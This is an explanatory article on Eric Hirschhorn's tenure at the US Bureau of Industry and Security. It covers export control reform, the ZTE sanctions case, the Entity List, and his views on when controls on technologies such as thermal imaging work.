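# Eric Hirschhorn on export control reform and controls on advanced technology

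## Who is Eric Hirschhorn, and what did the export control reform he led change?

Eric L. Hirschhorn is an American trade lawyer who headed the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from April 2010 to January 2017. BIS administers export controls, which legally restrict sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, usually by requiring a government licence. Most of its work concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses and range from machine tools to computer chips. Hirschhorn's term coincided with Export Control Reform, the Obama administration's programme to move less sensitive military items from the State Department's strict arms export rules to Commerce's more flexible ones. He has continued to comment on export controls since leaving office, most fully in Senate testimony in July 2019.

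Hirschhorn came to export controls by chance. In an interview with the freight industry news site FreightWaves, *Talking Trade with former BIS chief Eric Hirschhorn*, he recalled looking for work in the winter of 1976–77, after the congressman who employed him lost a Senate race. He joined President Carter's government reorganisation staff, where he worked on moving trade functions between departments. According to *Eric Hirschhorn*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, he was later Commerce's deputy assistant secretary for export administration in 1980 and 1981. Carter's defeat ended that job, and Hirschhorn spent the next 29 years in private practice, advising companies on export controls and sanctions. From 1986 he was also executive secretary of the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of eight trade associations that dealt with Commerce and State on behalf of exporters.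 He wrote the *Export Control and Embargo Handbook*, whose third edition came out shortly before he took over BIS.

Before Hirschhorn took charge of BIS in 2010, he had spent most of his career among the people and companies it regulates. He told FreightWaves that those years had convinced him that most exporters are trying to follow complicated rules and that BIS had never had the staff or money to do its job.

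### Two lists and two departments

The United States divides controlled exports between two lists. The State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers defence articles subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Nearly every item on it needs a licence for nearly every destination, and manufacturers must register with the department and pay a yearly fee whether or not they export. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List. Most of its entries give technical thresholds, and whether an item needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use.

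*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes how the Commerce Department handles an export license application. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has nine days to decide the application, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and any that disagrees with the outcome can appeal. The whole process, including appeals, should take no more than 90 days. In written answers printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), Hirschhorn said that the three other departments review almost all applications and that State has an equal vote with Commerce, Defense and Energy at every level.

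State handled arms licences separately and consulted Defense but not BIS, so State and BIS could reach opposite decisions on requests from the same exporter for the same destination. Hirschhorn told exporters in *Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn* (2010) that, as late as August 2010, the four departments that reviewed Commerce licences held different data and used different computer systems that could not communicate directly with each other.

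Arms export licensing at the State Department was also slowing down. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that State's median processing time had doubled from 13 days in 2002 to 26 in 2006, and that it had a backlog of more than 10,000 cases. Commerce's times had held fairly steady. GAO also said that neither department had systematically assessed whether its controls worked.

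Much of the trouble came from how officials decided which list an item belonged on. The Munitions List relied on "design intent", so a part made for a military vehicle was a munition, however ordinary its function. In a February 2011 speech, *Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn* (2011), Hirschhorn described two almost identical pivot blocks, which hold wheel axle assemblies together. An exporter could ship the one made for a fire truck to China without a licence, but could go to prison for shipping the one made for a military vehicle.

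### How the reform worked

President Obama ordered a review of the export control system in August 2009. In April 2010, the month Hirschhorn took office, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called for one licensing agency, one control list, one agency to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. Gates wanted a system that "dispenses with 95 percent of 'easy' cases" and concentrates on the rest. He also argued that the existing rules were pushing research and production offshore.

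The "see-through" rule was the usual example of that last problem. If a foreign-made product contained a single American part from the Munitions List, even a switch or a bolt, the entire product fell under US re-export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing products without American parts. In *Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn* (2013), his most detailed public account of the mechanics, Hirschhorn said the rule could apply to an Airbus A320 airliner.

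Hirschhorn was one of several people running the effort, and he has credited the others. He told FreightWaves that he began as a sceptic. He said that Assistant Secretary Kevin Wolf sat through the interagency meetings "day in and day out", and that Mike Froman and Brian Nilsson at the White House kept the departments working on the reform. Hirschhorn spent his first year largely in meetings with members of Congress and their staff. The Defense Department led the review of the Munitions List.

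That review went category by category. Defense and the military services named the items that still needed arms-level control, to replace catch-all entries with a "positive list" of specific articles. By Hirschhorn's account, the catch-alls generated more than half of the 85,000 licences that State issued each year. Items the reviewers did not name would move to Commerce. State and Commerce then published draft rules, took comments, notified Congress and issued final rules, usually with a 180-day delay so that companies could adjust. The rules for the first two categories, aircraft and gas turbine engines, took effect on 15 October 2013.

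Moving satellites off the Munitions List also required action by Congress, which had put them there by statute in 1998. Hirschhorn cited an industry association's estimate that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later, though he acknowledged that other factors had contributed. Congress restored the president's power to move satellites in January 2013, and final rules followed in May 2014.

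Commerce created the "600 series", a new set of entries on its control list, for the items that changed lists. A 600 series item needs a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applies, and Commerce's policy is to deny licences for countries under a US or UN arms embargo, including China. The main exception is the Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers 36 allied and partner countries. For former Munitions List items, the final user must be one of those 36 governments. The exporter must tell the customer how the item is classified, and the customer must agree in writing to follow the US rules, which restrict passing the item on.

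The last piece was a definition of "specially designed", a term that decides whether an unnamed part counts as military. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people nicknamed the 2013 version "catch and release". The definition first catches any part for use in or with a listed item, and anything whose particular properties give a listed item its controlled performance. Six exclusions then release some of what was caught, including fasteners such as screws and bolts, and parts equivalent to ones already in production for uncontrolled products. An exporter can apply most of the definition without knowing what the designer intended.

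### An F-16 bolt under the old rules and the new

Gates's favourite example was a bolt for an F-16 fighter, which the old rules controlled in much the same way as the aircraft. If a NATO ally's air force wanted to buy some, the maker had to register with the State Department, pay the fee, wait for a purchase order, apply for a licence and then wait weeks or possibly months for it.

The revised Munitions List does not name the bolt. The bolt would count as "specially designed" because it is a part for use in a listed aircraft, but the definition excludes fasteners. Unless another entry names it, the bolt now needs a licence only if the destination, buyer or intended use raises a concern.

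A bracket that fits only the F-16 is treated differently. If the Munitions List does not name it and none of the six exclusions applies, it goes into the 600 series. The exporter can send it to the ally's air force without a licence once the customer has signed the required statement. A sale to China is subject to the policy of denial. A foreign manufacturer can build the bracket into its own product and ship that product to most destinations free of US re-export rules if controlled American content is 25 percent or less. For China and other embargoed countries, the limit is zero.

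Hirschhorn insisted in 2013 that the transfer was "not a decontrol". That is accurate for the bracket but harder to defend for the bolt. He used the bolt in the same speech to illustrate the new, "right-sized" controls, but the definition mostly exempts it from them. In his more careful House testimony two years earlier, *Export Controls, Arms Sales, and Reform* (2011), he said that items specially designed for military use would stay under BIS control unless the agencies, including Defense, agreed otherwise.

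### What industry comments contributed

Commerce received more than 600 public comments on its draft rules, and Hirschhorn regards them as one of the main reasons the reform worked. He argued in his prepared statement, *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2019), that government engineers know the technology but do not always know what is already for sale around the world. In the military electronics category, for example, comments on the first draft led to such large changes that the departments published a second draft and asked for comments again.

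The drafts asked companies whether a control was too broad and whether it left out something the government ought to catch. Hirschhorn acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that companies had plenty to say on the first question and not much on the second. That is to be expected from firms with goods to sell, and it means their comments protect mainly against controls that are too broad. Defense and the other reviewing departments still have to spot the gaps.

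### Who said "higher walls around fewer items"?

The slogan most often attached to the reform, "higher walls around fewer items", did not start with Hirschhorn. An official named Hursch used it in 2010 to explain Gates's plan, according to DVIDS's *Official Explains Need for Export-control Reform*. The idea dates from 1990, when the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, promised "higher fences around fewer goods" as the first Bush administration proposed a shorter control list to CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later used the same image when he spoke of a "high fence around a small yard", as quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

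Hirschhorn used close variants of the slogan, but its exact wording does not appear in his main speeches and testimony from 2010 to 2019. He spoke of "higher fences" in August 2010. In May 2011 he told the House that a single tiered list would allow "higher walls around the export of our most sensitive items", and in the same testimony he credited Gates with the "higher wall".

He did specify some of the measures that made up the walls, including more frequent checks on foreign users, written assurances from customers, a merged screening list of more than 24,000 parties, and penalties for individuals as well as companies. The last of these became central to his view of enforcement, and the case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE later tested that view.

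### Results, and the aims that failed

In October 2016, Hirschhorn told the bureau's annual conference, "We have succeeded" (*Prepared Remarks of Eric L. Hirschhorn*, 2016). The State Department's licensing volume had fallen by 57 percent since October 2013. BIS had received more than 37,000 applications for transferred items, and exporters had made over 241,000 shipments of them, worth $15.4 billion. One company had replaced more than 1,200 licences with four.

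After leaving office, he told FreightWaves that the administration had finished 18 of the 21 Munitions List categories. He said BIS was issuing about 40,000 licences a year, up from about 20,000 when he arrived, and took about two weeks on each. He also said he had raised its funding from about $74 million to about $112 million a year.

These figures come from Hirschhorn himself, and they measure volume and speed. They do not show whether fewer sensitive items reached the wrong hands, a gap GAO had complained about in 2007. In 2016 he said the average wait for a licence for a transferred item was about 17 days, roughly as long as State had taken for the same goods. Exporters saved time mainly when they no longer needed a licence or could cover many orders with one.

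GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) provides an independent check on Hirschhorn's account of money and staff for at least part of the period. GAO found that BIS appropriations grew by $97 million, or 104 percent, between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. That implies a starting point of roughly $93 million, which falls between Hirschhorn's two figures, but the data do not go back to 2010 and so cannot confirm the lower one. The staffing numbers support his complaint more directly. The side of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS last did a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, under Hirschhorn, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017.

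Hirschhorn told the Senate in 2019 that BIS was "one deep". If the engineer who reviews machine tools breaks a leg, he said, the chemist can't fill in. He thought the bureau's budget should be raised from around $114 million to at least $130 million.

The reform mostly failed to achieve its larger aims. In August 2010 Hirschhorn announced that the administration was preparing a bill to merge the licensing work of BIS, State and the Treasury's sanctions office into an independent agency, and would seek action on it "in the near future". The Congressional Research Service found that the administration never made a specific proposal for such an agency. Six years after that announcement, Hirschhorn still called a single agency with a single set of regulations the "ultimate goal".

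The two lists never merged either. Officials planned to sort both into three matching tiers by sensitivity but postponed this, reportedly because they would have had to assign every munitions item to a tier before publishing any revised category. In May 2011 Hirschhorn hoped to align the lists within 12 months. The last three revised categories, which cover firearms, larger guns and ammunition, became final in January 2020, under President Trump.

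An early GAO review, *Export Controls*, named two likely obstacles: getting the agencies to agree on what to control, and getting Congress to approve the structural changes. The agencies slowly reached agreement, but the structural changes that needed legislation never happened. Partisanship does not seem to explain this, since Hirschhorn recalled that many Republicans supported the reform and that the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee once complained it was moving too slowly. Congress later wrote much of the revised Commerce system into permanent law in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

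Hirschhorn came to oppose the original plan for enforcement. In 2010 he presented a proposal to move BIS's criminal investigators to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. By 2016 he was arguing that licensing and enforcement work best in the same agency, and after leaving office he wanted the customs agency's export control work moved to BIS. He also thought BIS could take over regulating commercial sales of everything still on the Munitions List, with advice from Defense, State and the intelligence agencies.

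### Objections to the reform

Exporters complained most about complexity. A company that once assumed everything military needed a State licence now had to work through an order of review, a definition with six exclusions and a set of exceptions with their own conditions. Hirschhorn acknowledged the problem at a 2014 conference, saying "A more nuanced export control system means a more complex system," as reported in FreightWaves' *BIS: Export reform means more compliance responsibility*. He added that the government could have a simpler system if it controlled virtually everything. BIS offered online decision tools, weekly teleconferences and training to help exporters comply. His deputy Kevin Wolf had conceded in 2012 that the "specially designed" concept was inherently difficult to apply and did not fit the goal of a truly objective list.

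The other worry was that Commerce would watch arms exports less closely than State had. This worry has some basis, because Commerce does not require registration or regulate arms brokering or most defence services, and Hirschhorn advertised these differences to exporters. He answered that the 600 series kept the important restrictions, that customers' written statements gave investigators a paper trail, and that BIS had the only federal agents who worked exclusively on export controls. He also denied that Commerce routinely overrules Defense on national security.

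GAO's later findings give the critics some support, although they concern years after Hirschhorn had left. When State prepared to hand over control of firearms exports, Commerce had no direct access to State's internal watch list, according to FreightWaves' *GAO: State should share export control watch list*. In February 2025 GAO warned that BIS risked uneven monitoring of exports around the world because it lacked dedicated staff for its end-use checks. GAO's licensing review that June found that Defense, State and Energy still had no ready access to all the information BIS held on applications. Officials from those departments complained that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms. These findings don't show Commerce overruling Defense, but a department with an equal vote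 has less influence if it cannot see all the information on an application.

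## What does the ZTE case show about his view of enforcement?

The case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE partly supports Hirschhorn's view of enforcement. ZTE began to correct its lies to investigators only after BIS moved to cut off its American supplies, roughly as he would have predicted. But it then lied again about whether it had punished the employees involved.

Hirschhorn ran BIS during most of the ZTE investigation and at the time of the first sanction. The settlement, the 2018 export ban and the deal that ended the ban all came after he left in January 2017. He told the Senate Banking Committee in 2019 that he had helped develop the ZTE case and knew of the early Huawei investigation, but he declined to discuss either in detail. Readers therefore have to infer his view of the ZTE case mostly from his general statements about enforcement.

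### How ZTE supplied Iran

ZTE shipped about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran without licences between January 2010 and January 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. It had won two contracts to build Iranian phone networks, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and both required American components. ZTE planned to route the embargoed parts through Beijing 8-Star, an "isolation company" it controlled that had no trading history. In the end ZTE bought and shipped the parts itself, packed them among its own equipment and left them off the customs forms.

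Reuters exposed the trade in March 2012, and ZTE paused it. By November 2013 ZTE had decided to resume, and it sent millions of dollars' worth of more goods through a new isolation company during the investigation. ZTE told its lawyers that it had stopped, and they unknowingly repeated the lie to the government. About 13 employees then removed the later sales from the company's databases to hide them from forensic accountants. ZTE deleted those employees' emails every night.

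### The listing and the temporary licence

On 8 March 2016, BIS put ZTE and three affiliates on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports of items under US jurisdiction need a licence. Commerce would presume that it should deny any application, according to the law firm Goodwin's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes Sanctions on Chinese Global Telecommunications Manufacturer ZTE Corporation* (2016). This was a serious threat to ZTE, which bought about $2.6 billion worth of components a year from American firms. Those firms supplied 25 to 30 percent of its parts, according to Fortune's *China’s ZTE Will Pay Almost $900 Million in U.S. Sanctions Case* (2017).

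The ban was in full effect for only 16 days. On 24 March the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued a temporary general licence, after ZTE asked to come off the list and made binding commitments to the government. The licence restored the old rules for ZTE and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun. Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati's *Continuation of ZTE General License Until March 29, 2017* (2017) explains that the restrictions stayed in place for Beijing 8-Star and ZTE Parsian, the two affiliates that had signed the Iranian contracts alongside ZTE. BIS extended the licence three times under Hirschhorn and once more after he left. Each extension lasted only a few months, so BIS could reimpose the ban by letting the licence expire.

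### What happened after Hirschhorn left

In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of $1.19 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) divides this into $661 million to BIS, about $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and about $101 million to the Treasury. BIS suspended $300 million of its share for seven years. ZTE admitted 380 violations, of which 283 were shipments to North Korea and 96 concerned its efforts to obstruct the investigation. ZTE came off the Entity List on 29 March.

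The settlement also included a suspended denial order, a much harsher measure than an Entity List entry. If a company is on the Entity List, its suppliers can still apply for licences. A denial order bars the company from taking part in any transaction involving items under US jurisdiction, and bars everyone else from supplying it with those items or servicing the ones it already has.

BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018 and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2018). ZTE had told the government in letters of November 2016 and July 2017 that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees. In February 2018 BIS asked what had happened to them. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

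ZTE asked why it would knowingly risk an order that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. If paying $892 million had not made the company truthful, BIS argued, another $300 million was unlikely to. The choice was contested inside the government, where staff had recommended the lesser, monetary penalty, according to MassPoint's *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*.

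President Trump soon intervened, saying he was working with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE "back into business, fast", Law360 reported. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its entire board and accept a US-selected compliance team for ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the denial order on 13 July 2018, once ZTE had paid. Its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) allowed it to impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms.

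### Does the Entity List work the way he says?

Hirschhorn gave his fullest account of the Entity List in written answers to the Senate Banking Committee in 2019. He said it is formally "fairly low on the totem pole" of measures against a foreign company. It only requires suppliers to get a licence and imposes no fine or other penalty. The only milder measure he named was the Unverified List, which warns exporters that US officials have been unable to check where a company's goods end up.

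He thought the unofficial effect could be worse. Banks and large companies screen for risky customers with software that includes everyone on the Entity List. Many refuse to deal with a listed company even where the law would allow it.

Hirschhorn described the usual purpose of a listing as getting a company to "clean up its act". A company that shows it is complying and gives investigators the information they need can ask to come off the list. Without that possibility, he argued, a company has little reason to cooperate. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017) explains that a committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

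The early dates in the ZTE case fit his account well. ZTE misled investigators in meetings from August 2014 until at least January 2016. It began to correct its statements on 6 April 2016, four weeks after the listing and 13 days after the temporary licence. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* summarises a press report that the cut-off of American parts prompted the company to negotiate. The cut-off probably wasn't the only cause, because BIS already had internal documents describing the Iran scheme, which left ZTE with less to gain from further denial.

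The first false letter about discipline is harder to reconcile with his account. ZTE sent it on 30 November 2016, 12 days after BIS had extended its licence for the third time. Hirschhorn was still in office, and ZTE was still on the list and hoping to get off. Four months later the committee removed ZTE, saying that the company had carried out its undertakings and cooperated. BIS did not ask for details of the discipline until ZTE had been off the list for ten months.

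The prospect of removal therefore seems to have got ZTE to admit what BIS could already largely prove, but it did not make the company honest about things BIS had yet to check. The suspended penalties that replaced it didn't either, since ZTE repeated the lie in July 2017. Hirschhorn's mechanism works only if someone verifies a company's promises before the government gives up its leverage, and nobody verified ZTE's in time.

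The case provides little evidence about screening software, because the temporary licence was in force for almost the whole period. ZTE reported that its 2016 profit would have risen by 18 percent without the settlement. Any harm the listing did to ZTE's reputation did not stop the business from growing.

### Foreign-made goods and the Huawei rule

Hirschhorn also told the committee that the Entity List does not cover foreign-made items located outside the United States, even when an American company sells them. This was a simplification, because US rules already covered some foreign-made goods: those that contained enough controlled American parts and those that were the "direct product" of certain American technology. Hirschhorn had promoted BIS's online tools for applying both tests in his 2016 conference speech. But his answer described a real gap, which soon became important in the case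 of Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker.

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, citing an indictment that accused the company of violating Iran sanctions and obstructing justice. American firms then needed licences to supply Huawei, but a chip factory in Taiwan often did not, because its chips might contain little or no American content even if it made them with American machines.

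In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. A foreign factory that used certain American equipment or software to make a chip to Huawei's design now needed a US licence to deliver it. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so BIS widened the rule that August to cover those if the supplier knew they were for Huawei. The United States could then block the sale of a chip that had never been in the country and contained no American parts.

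For Huawei, then, a listing was no longer one of the milder measures. Hirschhorn's answer described how the list generally worked in 2019, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the later rule.

### Why he wants to punish individuals

Hirschhorn's insistence on pursuing individuals came from his years in private practice. He told FreightWaves that clients with a close or difficult case almost always asked him, "If this matter goes south, will the government go after individuals?" He concluded that people feared personal penalties in a way they did not fear corporate ones.

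Hirschhorn argued that companies act only through people. If a salesman keeps his commission while shareholders who had no part in the violation pay the fine, the government has done only half its job. A salesman who might lose his own export privileges or face prosecution has a much stronger reason to obey the law. Hirschhorn said he repeated this message in public and to BIS's agents, though he also told them that BIS wanted "compliance, not scalps".

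ZTE's bonuses are a good example of what he was worried about. The company accepted a record penalty, but employees who had signed a memo on evading US controls, or had helped to hide the evidence, received their bonuses as usual. BIS made much the same complaint in its 2018 order, writing that some of the most culpable employees had faced no consequences.

The government itself took little action against individuals in the case. While Hirschhorn was in office, BIS listed only companies. In March 2017, two months after he left, it put ZTE's former chief executive, Shi Lirong, on the Entity List because he had approved the plan to use shell companies. The criminal charges announced that month were against ZTE alone. The plea agreement also dealt with the dismissal of four officials, but for most of the others the government relied on ZTE to discipline its own staff. Hirschhorn's principle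 is harder to apply when the people responsible work in China for a company that wants to protect them.

Hirschhorn's one direct comment to FreightWaves on the case was that ZTE's size had not deterred BIS or the Justice Department from pursuing it. That is true of the investigation and the 2017 settlement, but the events of 2018 raised the separate question of whether the president would let a penalty stand.

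### Why he opposes bargaining with controls

In his 2019 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Hirschhorn objected to using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks, on a par with "beef, chicken, soybeans, and the like". He thought it even worse to bargain over enforcement. He argued that doing so shows potential violators they may be able to escape punishment, and that it undercuts law enforcement agents and public respect for the law. He also said it puts soldiers' lives at risk, since the controls exist to keep the best military technology from their adversaries.

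Hirschhorn said that people in the Obama administration had also wanted to make export controls negotiable in trade talks, and that he had successfully resisted. He considered bargaining over enforcement unique to the Trump administration. Senator Chris Van Hollen gave two examples at the hearing: the relief for ZTE, and Trump's suggestion that he might intervene in the case of Huawei's chief financial officer, whom Canada had arrested at US request, if it would help secure a trade deal. Hirschhorn agreed "emphatically" that the second was wrong.

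Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hirschhorn whether he could conceive of any circumstances in which the United States should weaken its export controls, or their enforcement, to win concessions on trade or human rights. He was not prepared to say that it could never happen, but "it would have to be an extraordinary case". He gave no example, but wrote that trading a Chinese telecoms company's extensive violations for farm exports did not qualify, and that Trump's suggestions of such a trade had seriously undermined the military and law enforcement. He didn't name ZTE, but this was the closest he came to judging the president's role.

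Nova Daly, a former Treasury official who testified beside him, disagreed. "National security is also economic security," he told the Senate Banking Committee, because a stronger economy can pay for a stronger military. In a written answer to Warren, he said the government would relax its trade laws only for agreements that brought greater benefits to national and economic security. The third witness, Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University, sided with Hirschhorn. He thought enforcement loses credibility if it seems to depend on how trade talks are going.

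Daly's argument is reasonable for deciding which goods to control, and Hirschhorn himself wanted officials to consider how controls affect American industry. The argument works less well for enforcement, because a company that expects its government to negotiate a way out has less reason to obey the law. The same objection came up again over the 2025 chip sales deals.

The 2018 settlement was not clearly lenient. ZTE paid far more than the $300 million it had originally stood to lose, and it accepted outside supervision for a decade. ITIF's *ZTE Sanctions* (2018), a commentary from a Washington technology think tank, called the fine and the compliance procedures "completely appropriate". In Hirschhorn's own account of the Entity List, a company also gets relief in return for complying with export law. The ZTE terms would have fitted that model fairly well if BIS had reached them on its own.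 His objection applies to the president's part in the settlement, because Trump had publicly tied relief for a company that broke the law to his own dealings with Xi.

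## When does he think technology controls work?

Hirschhorn thinks a technology control works when it targets a specific military use and the other countries that could supply the technology apply it too. He argued to the Senate Banking Committee in 2019 that if one country withholds a technology that several can make, an adversary will buy it from another supplier. Firms in the country with the control lose sales, and investors put their money into research and factories elsewhere, which weakens that country's industry. The country also can no longer track where the products go, because its own companies no longer sell them.

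He said unilateral controls are "like damming half a river", a comparison he had once heard. He would still allow them in "special circumstances", which he did not define. He also accepted that a country might refuse a sale on principle. Asked about technology used to repress China's Uyghurs, he said that withholding a widely available product may be a suitable foreign policy statement but has little or no practical effect on the government concerned.

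The alternative is to agree on controls with other suppliers. The United States does this through four groups. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose roughly 40 members agree on controls for conventional arms and dual-use items. Nova Daly, the former Treasury official, pointed out that members of these groups agree on what to list but each decides for itself which licences to grant, so companies in strict countries lose business to companies in lenient ones. By Hirschhorn's argument, then, the other suppliers have to refuse the sale as well as share a list.

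But he did not always treat availability as decisive. Senator Pat Toomey told him about Lycoming, a Pennsylvania maker of piston engines for small aircraft, which had been refused a licence to bid on a Chinese drone project. The design was decades old, and hundreds of Lycoming engines were already flying in China. By the logic of the half-dammed river, refusing to sell China more of them achieves very little. Hirschhorn answered that an international missile control agreement covers drones (though he thought it probably shouldn't any longer), that China puts much civilian technology to military use, and that Congress had barred sales to the Chinese military since 1989. He thought the government "largely" had the balance right but would not judge the Lycoming case.

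### The industries he cites

Hirschhorn believed tight American controls were largely responsible for the growth of foreign competitors in machine tools, commercial space and thermal imaging. Clients had told him as early as the 1990s that they were moving research abroad because of the controls. He thought the same thing had nearly happened with encryption and computers, but was avoided because the government relaxed its rules "somewhat" once it realised that the technology had already spread. He gave no figures for either, so those two examples rely on his own account.

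The Pentagon commissioned an independent check on two of the other three, satellites and machine tools. Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, found no compelling case that American controls explained the loss of market share in either. Growing foreign competence and the ordinary business cycle seemed to explain it better. American machine tool makers had also decided in the 1980s to concentrate on the domestic car industry and leave other markets to foreign firms.

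But Van Atta and colleagues also warned that industry's complaints could be valid despite the lack of firm numbers. Controls are one of many influences on a company's sales, and the damage may be irreversible by the time it shows up in market data. Some makers of advanced machine tools were already developing products overseas because of the controls. According to Via Satellite's *Dollars And Sense* (2005), the State Department by law considered only security when it reviewed transfers in the satellite business, and more and more foreign suppliers were advertising their components as "ITAR free". This evidence supports Hirschhorn's claim that controls push research abroad more strongly than his claim that they largely created the foreign competition.

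### Thermal imaging

Thermal imaging is the example Hirschhorn knew best and discussed in most depth. A thermal camera detects heat with a chip called a focal plane array and turns it into a picture. The most sensitive detectors must be kept extremely cold, which makes them expensive and fragile. Uncooled detectors work at room temperature, and as they improved, firefighters, building inspectors and carmakers began buying cameras that had mostly been military equipment.

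American licensing did not keep up with this market. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2002) reported that Matthew Borman, a Commerce official, said in February 2002 that problems with night vision licences had gone on for several years and had recently got worse. Commerce planned to take the dispute to policymakers at State and Defense.

In October 2003, Hirschhorn, then a lawyer for exporters, predicted that production and leadership would soon move offshore. He did so in *Export Issues for Military Sensors: The Fork in the Road*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by the Army's night vision laboratory, which he quoted to the Senate Banking Committee 16 years later. He wrote that export restrictions had created a shortage abroad and that foreign products were rushing to fill it. Those products might not yet match American standards, but they would "get there quickly" unless the government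 relaxed its "overcontrol".

The first good data came three years later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) surveyed the industry with Army support. Between 2001 and 2005, American manufacturers' sales of imaging and sensor products rose from $2.55 billion to more than $3.8 billion. Their exports also grew, and the industry added about 3,000 jobs, so it did not seem about to leave. But American exports of uncooled thermal devices fell by 63.9 percent, from $54.6 million to $19.7 million, while foreign manufacturers' exports of these devices did not fall.

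Manufacturers blamed the controls for the decline. Five major American producers said the rules kept them from exporting their higher-resolution uncooled products at all, while European firms were exporting equivalents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Thermal Imaging Industry Brief*, a summary of the same study, reported that major firms had set up factories abroad or were considering it. Exporters needed a licence to send an uncooled camera anywhere except Canada, yet two-thirds of the licences Commerce approved were for the European Union and Japan. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame them, but the decline was concentrated in the product they said the rules hurt most.

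In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped most licence requirements for lower-resolution uncooled cameras going to civilian buyers in allied countries. American firms exported 68 percent more uncooled dual-use cameras in 2010 than the year before, according to the BIS *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012). The timing suggests that the old rule had been holding back sales, although the world economy was also recovering from a recession.

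BIS produced the 2012 assessment while Hirschhorn was in charge, so it is not independent evidence for his view, but it does contain useful detail about foreign competition. American companies named 106 foreign competitors, including 11 in Israel and eight in China. About half of the American camera makers that bought uncooled detectors got at least some of them abroad, mainly from France and Israel. France, a Wassenaar member, had much less restrictive licensing policies than the United States and allowed sales to China, so American controls alone could not close off that source.

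The assessment also estimated that the American share of world night vision exports fell from 18.6 percent in 2002 to 8.2 percent in 2010. That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the trade codes behind it also cover other products and because the 2006 study had put the American share of imaging and sensor exports at 10.8 percent in 2005, slightly up from 2001. China and South Korea gained the most share. The European Union lost share despite its easier licensing, which suggests that American controls were not the main cause of the American decline.

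Chinese firms have since become much stronger. *From challenger to leader*, by the French market research firm Yole Group, says that by 2023 Chinese manufacturers had narrowed the performance gap and had large production capacity and competitive prices. Yole Group's *Thermal Imaging and Sensing Industry Reaches $7 Billion Milestone* (2025) reports that the Chinese companies Hikmicro and Raytron expanded rapidly in 2024 while Western firms faced saturated home markets. Hirschhorn was right about the direction, but the change took much longer than he predicted. China's large home market and production capacity are another possible explanation for the change.

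There is fairly good evidence that controls cut American exports of uncooled cameras and encouraged some firms to build abroad. The evidence that foreign industries would have stayed small under looser rules is much weaker. Hirschhorn was cautious on this point in 2019, when he wrote that other countries "might have had less of an incentive" to build their own industries if the United States had been "a shade more reasonable". Export figures also leave out any military benefit from delaying an adversary, which could justify some lost sales.

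In office, he sought to tighten some rules as well as loosen others. A proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) would have widened some Commerce controls on night vision items, removed some licence exceptions and extended restrictions on how buyers could use certain cameras.

### ECRA and the foreign investment committee

Congress took up many of these questions in ECRA, the 2018 law that made Commerce's export controls permanent. Until then the controls had rested on a 1979 statute that kept expiring, and presidents had kept them in force with emergency powers renewed every year. ECRA also required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled, and required Commerce to control their export.

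The law's requirements are close to Hirschhorn's own tests. Before officials add a technology to the controls, they must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. They must invite public comment and then seek agreement from other countries to control it too.

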